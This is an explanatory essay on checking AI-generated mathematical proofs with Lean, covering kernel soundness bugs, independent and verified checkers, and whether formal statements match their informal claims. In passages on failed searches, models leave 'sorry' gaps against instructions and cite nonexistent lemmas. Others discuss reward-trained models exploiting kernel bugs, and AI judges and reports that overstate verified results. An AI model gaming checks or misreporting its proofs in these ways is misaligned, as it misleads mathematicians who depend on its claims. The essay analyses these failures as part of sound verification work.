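The 344 unsolved Erdős problems show why soundness is so valuable in a search. The system gave up on a problem after 3,000 sessions. Suppose each of those sessions had instead produced a wrong prose proof, and a very good critic had accepted one wrong proof in 1,000, independently each time. At least one wrong proof would have passed for about 95 percent of the unsolved problems. The researchers would have had to separate nine real solutions from false solutions to about 327 problems. Because Lean checked the proofs, the failed sessions used only computing time.

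The failed attempts contained arguments that might mislead a critic. The model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words and ended in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, even when instructed not to. Other attempts relied on nonexistent lemmas that the model described as established results from the literature. Either might pass for a finished proof in prose, but in Lean the "sorry" shows that the proof is incomplete.

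Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the basic loop on the nine solved problems, and it solved all of them. This doesn't show that the basic loop would have found the same nine among 353, since they tried it only where a proof was known to exist. The elaborate system cost two to five times less on two of the problems but about twice as much on most of the others the researchers compared. The few hundred dollars per solved problem leaves out the cost of the 344 failures. The model mattered more than the search method. The same loop with smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine, and neither did AlphaProof alone.

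Better models have since made more progress on the same 492 conjectures. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that the best general-purpose model had settled 147 of them by August 2026. This count is not quite comparable with the earlier one, because it includes conjectures that the model disproved. A proof search is also not guaranteed to finish. *OEIS Open* (2026), which presents this benchmark, points out that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof.

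Mathematicians also use Lean to check their own work. Taylor describes papers of more than 100 pages that divide into five or six parts, where a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Once Lean has confirmed a part, the mathematicians can build on it and take more risks elsewhere. A language model writes the Lean code, and Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to confirm that the model had formalized the papers correctly.

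### What it costs to run a check

Checking a huge proof can take a powerful computer. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, and the proof was 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his own machine ran out of memory. He said he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

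People without a machine that can compile the source have to rely on someone else's report that the proof passed. An export makes this less of a problem, because it can be checked without compiling the source. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland's instructions call for about 100 gigabytes of memory to run comparator, or 50 to run con-leche alone. Most laptops have less than that, but a machine with enough memory is cheap to rent for an hour.

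A shorter proof helps more. Volunteers tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that this would have removed only about 8 percent of it. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, instead rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a high-end cloud machine, while the rewrite takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

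A rewrite this drastic could easily have introduced a mistake. The five statements stayed the same in Lean, so rerunning the checks was enough to verify the new version. If both versions had been in prose, experts would have had to review the new one from the beginning.

### A theorem without an explanation

People can use a theorem the kernel has checked even if they know nothing about how the proof works. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an open question. Volunteers have combined the proof with an existing Lean development to obtain Robin's inequality, which concerns the sum of a whole number's divisors. They didn't need to understand the 17 million lines to do this, just as a programmer can call a function without reading its code.

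But mathematicians usually want a proof to show why a theorem is true, so that they can use its ideas elsewhere. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results that appeared on November 20 by how "digested" they were. All three relied heavily on AI, and all have Lean proofs. The first, about equations for an idealized fluid, also has a human-readable proof. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations for ordinary fluids, has a technically readable paper with a broadly clear strategy, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann hypothesis comes last because its proof existed only in Lean. Two days later, according to Maier, nobody could explain it in full, including Alpöge, who had withheld a prose version of more than 250,000 pages.

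Terence Tao had worried about this in a September 3 post on the Navier–Stokes problem, which was then still open (Tao, 2026). Engineers already model fluids well, so the answer would have little direct practical use. The problem is valuable mostly for the methods people develop while trying to solve it. Tao feared an AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A sound check does not prevent this and may make it more likely, because it lets people accept a proof before anyone has understood it.

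People who study a verified proof know that the argument works, so they won't spend time on it only to discover a fatal error. Within a day or so, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had mapped the Lean code into 14 components and identified the one hard estimate on which the rest depends. Rubinstein began a guide in the style of classical number theory, which reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which rests on 13 numbered hypotheses that the guide does not prove. The shorter Lean proof should also help. Jay estimates that it would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages at the original's ratio of code to prose.

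Any such explanation needs its own review, because the kernel checks only the Lean code. Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the written proof and the Lean proof OpenAI announced for a Navier–Stokes result do not correspond. The successful Lean check therefore did not establish that the written argument was right. Rubinstein wrote the guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. Lean would not detect an error in the guide, though such an error would not affect the theorem.

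## Errors in proof checkers and how they are contained

A Lean proof is only as reliable as the kernel that accepted it, and the kernel is a program that can have bugs. If it omits a check that the logic requires, it may accept a proof of something false. Lean could then be used to prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Suppose a kernel has accepted both *p* and "not *p*". For any other statement *q*, "*p* or *q*" is true because *p* is. But "not *p*" rules out the first half, so *q* must be true. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof, and one valid line derives any statement from it:

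```
theorem anything (q : Prop) (h : False) : q := h.elim
```

The line is harmless as long as nobody can supply *h*. If a kernel bug lets someone prove `False`, they can then prove the Riemann hypothesis, or its negation. Unlike a `sorry`, the bug may leave no trace in the axiom listing.

A proof of `False` could come from a fault in Lean's logic or in the program that implements it. In a 2023 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Mario Carneiro, who wrote a thesis on Lean's logic, worried more about the program, because a big program leaves a lot of room for trivial errors. Work by Werner and Carneiro shows that the logic is free of contradictions if a well-studied set theory is, namely the usual axioms plus infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic and this set theory prove exactly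 the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its release history. But in 2026, AI models made such bugs much easier to find.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

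On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda accepted it. But the disproof was invalid, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel lacked a check in its handling of certain data types. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one elsewhere. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

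On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the problem. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, warned that the bug could also let invalid proofs pass comparator, the tool recommended for proofs from untrusted authors. The notes advised users to update nanoda as well.

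Kumar believes that the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find bugs like this. In either case, each checker had a different bug, and a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers therefore protect better against accidents than against someone who searches for a proof that they all wrongly accept.

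An author could hardly have triggered the Lean bug by accident. Lean's elaborator, which processes ordinary source code, performs the check that the kernel lacked, and only a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel can bypass that check. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could still tamper with Lean's compiled files or memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input whatever route it takes.

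### The search for more bugs

The Collatz bug was one of many that people found with AI that year. In March, de Moura's *Who Watches the Provers?* (2026) discussed bugs that people had found in Rocq, another proof assistant, using Claude. On July 22, three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting this bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and that such a program already had more direct ways to interfere.

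After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes and fixed them in six changes to the code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies these changes and the two earlier fixes by how serious the problem was:

| Source of the report | Could it make the kernel accept a falsehood? | Could it deceive comparator running only the official kernel? |
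|---|---|---|
| Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No |
| Kumar and Gopinathan (Collatz) | Yes | Yes |
| Search with OpenAI, one fix | Yes | Yes |
| Search with OpenAI, two fixes | Yes | No |
| Search with OpenAI, one fix | Possibly | No |
| Search with OpenAI, two fixes | Not as far as anyone knows | No |

So only two of the eight could affect someone who followed the official advice for untrusted proofs, and also running an up-to-date nanoda would have protected against both. De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, covering the wider bug hunt.

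Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying the blue check marks of a finished proof beside a few lines of nonsense. The security company had found the cause, a fault in a low-level function for cutting pieces out of text, while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The function is part of Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use, and the fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

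### More checkers, and a file that cannot run

Lean's developers responded first by making independent checks easier to run. A public website for comparator now uses nanoda by default and updates it daily. Lean 4.35.0 also added a command, `lake check`, that exports a finished project and rechecks it with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. Everything runs in a sandbox, which limits what the project's code can do to the rest of the computer. The exported file contains no programs, so the recheck is safe from attacks like the one Hulin's bug allowed.

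A stricter mode, `lake check --paranoid`, adds four kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. This mode also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might return a wrong answer (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026).

Having many kernels may give less protection than their number suggests. Lean4lean, for example, is a port of the official kernel and had the Collatz bug too. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, describes it in *Checker "lean4lean"* as "not really an independent implementation". In late November, the Arena compared 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron accepted none of them. Nine other checkers accepted between one and six each, and six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof. As with the 27 missile programs,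 separate authors had trouble with the same case.

The official kernel's developers add a test for each bug they repair, so its perfect score shows that known bugs have not returned, but it can't be used to estimate how many unknown ones remain.

Running several kernels also becomes harder as proofs grow. One Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current approach to external checking won't work at that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

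### Kernels that come with a proof

Another response is to prove that a checker never accepts a falsehood. Carneiro has worked on such a proof for lean4lean for several years. In August the proof did not yet cover the part of the kernel with the Collatz bug, and de Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the bug.

Breitner, who works for the organization that develops Lean, didn't want to wait, so on July 30 he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. Every accepted proof would then come with a certificate. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that this checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. He then turned to a checker that needs only one proof, which covers everything it could ever accept. Claude wrote both the checker, called con-leche, and its proof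 under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, in which each Lean expression stands for a set. A proposition's set is empty exactly when the proposition is false. If con-leche accepts a proof, the object that stands for the proof must belong to the proposition's set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of `False`. This holds for every input, including any that an attacker designs, and it rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz bug.

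The guarantee still depends on three things outside the proof. First, the set theory must be consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

Second, the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could have let a wrong proof through, but only if the proof happened to trigger it. Other kernels can recheck the proof. The Arena's valid tests include one named con-leche, apparently an export of the project, and nanoda accepts it.

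Third, the proof is about con-leche's source code, but the computer runs the output of Lean's compiler, supported by Lean's runtime. The false Fermat proof exploited an error in that runtime. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to get a false proof past both programs, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

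Con-leche and con-ron share an algorithm, so they are not independent in the usual sense. They don't need to be, because the consistency proof covers the part they share. But a mistake in the set theory or in the consistency proof would affect both, and con-ron also depends on Aeneas having translated the Rust code correctly.

The extra assurance does not slow checking. De Moura reports that con-leche checks Mathlib with 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. However, con-leche is not fully complete, since it declined six of the Arena's 150 valid proofs.

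### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published on July 30, he wrote that he knew of no instance where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda had also accepted the false disproof. He compares storing huge proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

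Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs from the search with OpenAI. This doesn't contradict Paulson, who was describing the cases he knew of before that report. At least one of the bugs shows that a second checker can help, since it could be used to get a false proof past comparator with the official kernel but not past nanoda. But people found that bug by looking for it. Neither de Moura nor Paulson describes a second checker exposing a published false theorem that the kernel had accepted, so Paulson's observation may still hold for errors of that kind.

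His main argument is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's relatives HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few basic principles and derive complicated data types and recursive functions from them. The code that does this is outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't produce a false theorem. Lean builds rules for complicated data types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice. (He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.)

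Lean's developers seem to accept part of this criticism, since they are simplifying the kernel's rules to make checkers easier to write. Breitner agrees that the code for these data types was complicated enough to be error-prone, but thinks people exaggerated their doubts about the underlying theory.

Paulson's alternative is to have the proof assistant prevent any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, which makes stored proofs unnecessary. But stored proofs also let people check a proof without running its author's code, a benefit he doesn't discuss. That is a strong reason to accept the extra storage when a proof comes from an unknown author or an AI agent.

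### How kernel bugs differ from a critic's mistakes

By the strict definition, a kernel with one soundness bug is as unsound as an AI critic. It may be worse than a critic if someone knows how to exploit the bug, since that person can use it to prove anything. In practice, kernels and critics differ in how often people encounter such errors and what they can do about them.

Ordinary proofs did not trigger the known Lean bugs, which required programs that bypass the usual route to the kernel. In the Arena, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, which includes all the repairs listed above, still accepts Mathlib, so none of Mathlib's theorems depends on one of those bugs. AI critics, by contrast, make mistakes in everyday use, including on honest work.

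Each kernel bug was also a specific missing check. Once someone identified it, the developers could add the check, keep the false proof as a test, and run the corrected kernel on older proofs. An AI critic that overlooks a certain kind of error can't be fixed by adding a missing check. More training may make the mistake less common, but it can also change the critic's other verdicts, so developers have to measure its error rates again.

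The Collatz case led some people to conclude that a Lean check means little, especially if AI models might cheat. Buzzard rejected both this view and the opposite one, that a paper with Lean code must be correct, in a November post on the Xena blog. There is little sign so far of models cheating by exploiting bugs in Lean. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to do this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

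This is one expert's experience, though Breitner is well placed to hear of such cases. It may not hold for models that are rewarded in training when Lean accepts their proofs. The arithmetic model that learned to write "python" was not told to cheat either. A kernel bug is much harder to find by chance, but a model that found one could earn full reward for any statement, true or false, until the developers noticed or another kernel rejected the proofs.

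## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel with no bugs can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. It checks only whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but the claim people care about is usually a sentence in a paper. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as that informal claim. Comparator can confirm that two formal statements match, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, but someone still has to judge whether the trusted statement is faithful.

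This judgement matters more now that AI models do much of the translation from prose into Lean, which researchers call *automatic formalization* or autoformalization.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In his November post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version equivalent to this one:

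```
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The second line reads "for every natural number *n* greater than 2 and all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is not equal to *c*^*n*". This statement is false, even though it looks right and Lean compiles it, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 would repair it.

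Anyone who tried to prove this version would fail, and would probably find out why. A mistake that leaves the statement true is harder to notice. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, imagine a model that should translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". The new statement is also true, so Lean will accept a proof of it without reporting an error.

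Lean's default values can also make a formal statement differ from what was meant. Its function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A theorem about "the smallest number with this property" may therefore have a valid Lean proof even though no number has the property.

### How much there is to read

The length of a proof has little to do with how hard its statement is to check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an 18-page proof about Erdős's unit distance problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean. A reader can skip nearly all of those lines, because only the final statement and the definitions it uses determine what was proved. If those definitions are already in Mathlib, which experts have reviewed, there may be very little left to read.

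| Claim | What a reader must check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line |
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Nine lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Up to about 10,000 lines |

The second row comes from a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model. Its Lean statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a rigged result (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes far more code because Mathlib lacks some of the basic concepts. Buzzard puts the total at over 10,000 lines, though some of these may be supporting proofs that a reader could skip.

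Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to the classification, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called *sporadic* groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of this classification. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of all the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups' definitions.

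### When a proof is evidence for the statement

Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that this formal statement says what was meant. Suppose the definition of one sporadic group contained a mistake and described some other group. The real sporadic group would then be missing from the list, and mathematicians know from the existing proof of the classification that it belongs there. The formal theorem would therefore be false and impossible to prove in Lean.

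This reasoning does not cover mistakes that make the list too long. If the definition of an infinite family were too loose, it would admit groups that do not belong, and the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would become easier to prove. A family that admitted every group would make the theorem trivial. Someone could look for such a mistake by checking whether the Lean proof goes through the difficult stages of the human proof, since a trivial theorem would not need them.

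A proof is also weaker evidence that a formal statement is faithful if the system was unlikely to prove a faithful version. Suppose that of 1,000 formal statements, 900 are faithful, 50 are misstatements that are false, and 50 are misstatements that are easy to prove. The system proves 80 percent of the easy misstatements and none of the false ones. If the faithful statements are well-known theorems and the system proves 90 percent of them, it proves 810 faithful statements and 40 misstatements, so about 5 percent of its proofs are of misstatements. If the faithful statements are open problems and it proves 2 percent of them, it proves 18 faithful statements and the same 40 misstatements, so the share rises to about 69 percent.

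Buzzard's argument is therefore strongest for a theorem like the classification, which people already knew to be true and had good reason to think a machine could prove. A Lean proof of a famous open problem is much weaker evidence that the formal statement is right, so someone should read that statement closely before accepting the result.

### 722 papers and how many had Lean proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more later. It did not say how many, and other sources have counted them differently.

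According to the French news report *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026), Lean had checked the main result of 162 of the 722 papers, or 22 percent. Leech and colleagues wrote two days later that 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate, apparently meaning 42 percent of the 372 problems. The two figures nearly agree if the 162 counts problems rather than papers, since 162 is 44 percent of 372.

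| Source | Date | Figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus | October 8 | 162 of 722 (22%) | Papers whose main result Lean has checked, though possibly problems |
| Leech and colleagues | October 10 | 42% | Problems with a complete Lean certificate |
| Xena | November 12 | About 45% | Papers with some Lean code |
| Xena | November 12 | About 38 of 290 (13%) | Theorems with Lean code that does not state the paper's main result |

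Buzzard's two figures also seem to be counts of different things, because 290 is 40 percent of 722. The 38 cases are the most relevant here. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this result an impressive achievement, but it is not the conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

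OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code always covered the main result, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main result. Leech and colleagues reported on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that, for many of the papers, people had still not done all the checks he recommends, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

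OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, so formalization prevents this kind of mistake. The withdrawals are weak evidence for that, because they stem from a single error and more than half the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would probably have fallen among those anyway. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the release's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

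### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

Even if the formal statement is faithful, a Lean proof may use a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the theorem that if *x* ≥ −1, then *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0. The theorem is true because the polynomial equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and neither factor is negative. They wrote a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product equals −1, but the polynomial equals 1.

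When asked to write an incorrect proof in Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead found the correct factorization and returned a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but it had not checked the argument the model was supposed to translate.

The usual procedure for automatic formalization encourages models to depart from the written proof. A model uses that proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. If the written proof contains a fatal error, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model can succeed only by changing the argument. Models can also change correct arguments. In another test, the model dropped a step of a correct proof about matrices and found a shorter route.

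The same thing happened in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One of its lemmas concerns an operation that partly reverses differentiation. In the written version, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of the input is enough to control *m* derivatives of the output. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5.

The paper and the Lean proof both break the input into waves and add up infinitely many contributions. These shrink like 1/*k*³ in the paper, where *k* measures a wave's frequency, and like 1/*k*⁴ in the Lean proof, which requires one more derivative. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite for any power above 2, so either approach can work. The extra requirement causes no problem in the rest of the Lean proof, because the functions involved have as many derivatives as needed. But Lean has not checked the paper's stronger claim, which requires one derivative fewer.

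Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate of how pressure affects the flow. The Lean version uses a different argument to reach a different bound, which depends on an additional quantity. They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

These mismatches weaken the evidence for the paper, but not for the final theorem. If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel is right, the theorem is true regardless of the paper. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives, or to learn the method, has to check the written proof in the ordinary way. The opposite can also happen. For Lech's conjecture, the code may faithfully follow part of the paper, but it doesn't prove the main theorem.

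### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic formalization. They show that deciding whether certain mathematical texts make sense is harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

They imagine a textbook with a long list of equations, each containing a number *n* and several unknowns. For each equation, the author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which there is no solution in natural numbers, then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* is undefined if *N* does not exist. For the equation *x* + *y* = *n*, for example, every *n* has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so there is no such *N*.

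A faithful translator should decline to translate the remark in that case. To do so reliably, it would have to know whether *N* exists for each equation in the list. Even a device that solved the halting problem would not be enough. It could settle whether a given *n* has a solution, but if every *n* has one, the search for an *n* without one would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works for every equation with at least nine unknowns either, using results about Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns the solvability of equations in whole numbers. They also state, informally, that faithful translation in general is harder than any computational problem.

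A model that tries translations until Lean accepts one can define *N* with Lean's function for the least element of a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. In that case *r* equals 1, the algebra still works, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the textbook never defined.

The theorem concerns a translator that gives the right answer for every text, including texts built to be as hard as possible. Human translators can't meet that standard either, as far as anyone knows. A cautious translator could refuse to write "the smallest *n*" until it had a Lean proof that one exists. It would never make this mistake, but it would reject some texts that make sense. Program verifiers have the same trade-off, and people still use them to prove useful programs correct, even though no verifier can settle every question about every program.

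Most mistranslations in practice also have simpler causes. For example, the Lean code may have *m* + 5 where the paper has *m* + 4, or "prime" where it should have "odd". A reader can notice such errors without solving the halting problem. The theorem explains why no translator can be perfect, but it gives no estimate of how often current models go wrong.

### Ways to check a statement

The most direct check is for an expert to read the statement. Good organization makes this much easier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that includes a file listing twelve main results, along with the name, location and axioms of each Lean theorem. To check the translation, a reader can read those twelve statements and any new definitions they use instead of 249 pages.

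Most people will still rely on someone else's reading of the formal statement. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but describes this as basically an appeal to authority. That seems right for anyone who has neither read the statement nor run the check, although this authority is easier to audit than most because anyone with the skill can do both.

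Once mathematicians have agreed on a formal definition of the zeta function, they can use it in thousands of statements without reviewing it each time. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, which collects hard problems for AI systems to solve, relies on such shared definitions. Its problems should be statable mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional setup, and each is reviewed before it is added. An error in a shared definition affects every theorem that uses it, but heavy use also makes the error more likely to be found, because people will try to prove familiar facts and fail.

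A third approach is to have the Lean statement translated back into prose, ideally by a person or model that has not seen the original, and compare the result with the original. This can expose a missing condition or a wrong word, but the translation back can also hide an error. Someone might render the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is not equal to *c*^*n*". A reader who takes the natural numbers to start at 1 would approve it. Bastounis and colleagues make the same objection to translating whole proofs back into prose, because someone must then check that the new text is faithful to the Lean code and that its argument matches the original.

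It is often better to test the definitions by proving things that should follow from them. Trying zero and a few small numbers exposes the Fermat mistake at once. The sporadic groups allow an unusually strong test, because each is the only finite simple group with its number of elements. The smallest has 7,920. If Lean proves that the group in Tau Ceti's definition is simple and has 7,920 elements, it must be the right one, however complicated the definition is. Doing this for all 26 would let a reader check a short list of numbers instead of thousands of lines, though the infinite families would need their own tests.

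For most concepts, no short list of facts is enough to show that a formal definition captures what was meant. A definition, like software, can pass every test someone thought of and still be wrong in a case nobody tried.

### AI judges of faithfulness

Someone with thousands of statements to check may ask an AI model to compare each with the original. The largest public attempt went badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the project relied mainly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

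Lean users soon objected. Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0 percent. If he is right, every translation that passed the checks for that book was wrong. Brian Nugent concluded from the algebraic geometry material that the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These comments concern particular books, so they do not give an error rate for all 45,000 declarations or for newer models. But they show that a project can report tens of thousands of verified declarations while its faithfulness checks miss basic errors.

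AI models can do better when they look for a specific mismatch. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected the Navier–Stokes lemma had been mistranslated, and asked for any discrepancies. In less than three and a half minutes, it identified the page of the paper and the lines of code where *m* + 4 had become *m* + 5. The prompt was leading, but a reader can confirm a specific objection like this one by comparing the two passages.

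Using an AI judge to approve formal statements adds the weaknesses of AI critics to a process that otherwise relies on exact checks. Suppose a judge accepts 10 percent of unfaithful statements. If a translator produces 50 unfaithful statements that are still provable, the judge will accept about five, and the kernel will accept the proofs of all five. As with any other critic, the outcome is worse if the system can try again after each rejection or trains on the judge's verdicts.

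The classification Yin proposed in August 2026 ranks checks by who or what supplies the specification, which makes it easier to see where the authority of a check's verdict comes from.

| Level | Source of the specification | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem's text or code | The output matches those rules |
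| L2 | An independent source, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | A property encoded in a system that can decide it | The property holds, with no case missed |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout that domain |
| L5 | A system that could settle any property at all | Impossible to achieve |

Lean's kernel is at L4. But if a language model wrote the theorem's statement, Yin places the statement at L0, because only the model's declaration connects it to the original claim. A second model acting as a judge does not raise the level. The judge is separate from the model that wrote the statement but may make the same kinds of mistake, so Yin calls this check L0 "masked as L2".

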